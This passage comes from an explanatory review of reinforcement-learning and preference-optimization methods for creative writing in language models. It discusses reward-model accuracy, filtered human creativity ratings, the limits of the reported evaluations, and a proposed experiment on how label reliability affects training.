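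| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 59.1 | 15.5 | 25.4 |

The most useful comparison for a developer is between RLCS and a version that differs only in using the weaker Bradley-Terry reward model. People preferred the stories from full RLCS 62.7 per cent of the time. This is fairly direct evidence that a more accurate reward model produces better stories. But the result doesn't isolate the effect of cleaner labels, because one reward model reasons about a pair of stories while the other gives each story a score.

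The 68 per cent also measures agreement about which continuation was better, not which was more original. The paper's abstract calls this agreement with human "creativity judgments", but the reasons the screenwriters gave for their choices concerned coherence, consistent characters and dramatic impact. The researchers say they collected ratings of creativity on a scale from 1 to 12, alongside coherence and engagement, but they report only overall win rates. They don't report how often the screenwriters agreed with each other, so readers can't estimate how many of the 500 test labels are wrong.

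### Training on human creativity ratings

*RLMR* (2025) also uses reinforcement learning for creative writing, with a reward for qualities such as literariness and emotional expression. *Creative Preference Optimization* (Ismayilzada, Laverghetta and colleagues, 2025) probably describes the published training run closest to an originality project. They assembled more than 200,000 responses that people wrote for over 30 psychological tests of creativity. At least two raters scored each response for creativity, and some responses had as many as 75.

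To clean the ratings, the researchers fitted a statistical model that estimates how informative each rater is and dropped the least informative ones. They then combined the remaining raters' scores and kept only responses on which the raters fully agreed for training. They made 42,058 preference pairs from the English responses, marking the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred. They acknowledge that requiring full agreement may hide genuine differences between raters.

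They then trained two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, with a modified version of DPO. The loss weights each pair by automatic measures of how novel, diverse, surprising or good the preferred response is, so a pair with an unusual preferred response counts for more. This should push the model toward unusual text, but it also gives a wrong label more influence when the wrongly preferred response is unusual.

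On automatic measures, the trained models produced more novel, diverse and surprising text than GPT-4o and the other existing models, partly because the researchers had used the same measures to weight the training pairs. Ordinary DPO on the same pairs, without the weights, is a fairer test of the human ratings. Models trained this way also beat the existing models on these measures, which suggests that carefully filtered creativity ratings can move a language model in the intended direction.

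The human check was small, with only 320 comparisons between five versions of the new method and four other models. People compared sentence completions, which are much shorter than stories, written for four prompts. Each pairing got about 16 comparisons, which gives a standard error of 12 or 13 percentage points. The version trained for novelty, diversity and surprise beat all four other models, so the overall direction is believable, but the individual win rates are very uncertain. Ismayilzada and colleagues also noticed that the new models were more likely to write unsafe or toxic text even when the prompt didn't ask for it, possibly because their dataset includes tests of malevolent creativity.

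Ismayilzada and colleagues did not train a comparison model on the ratings they had discarded, so their results don't show how much the cleaning helped. No published experiment seems to have varied the reliability of human creativity labels while holding everything else fixed. A developer with ten ratings for each story could test this by training three reward models on the same pairs, labelled using one rating, the average of three and the average of all ten. If a single rater's reliability were 0.2, about 65, 73 and 82 per cent of the labels would be correct, respectively.

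The developer would then use each reward model to train a separate copy of the same language model, and new readers would compare the copies' stories for originality. The three copies should end up equally far from the original model, which may require a different λ for each. Noisier labels produce smaller reward gaps, so with the same λ the copy trained on single ratings would change least, and the developer could mistake the effect of weaker training for the effect of worse labels.
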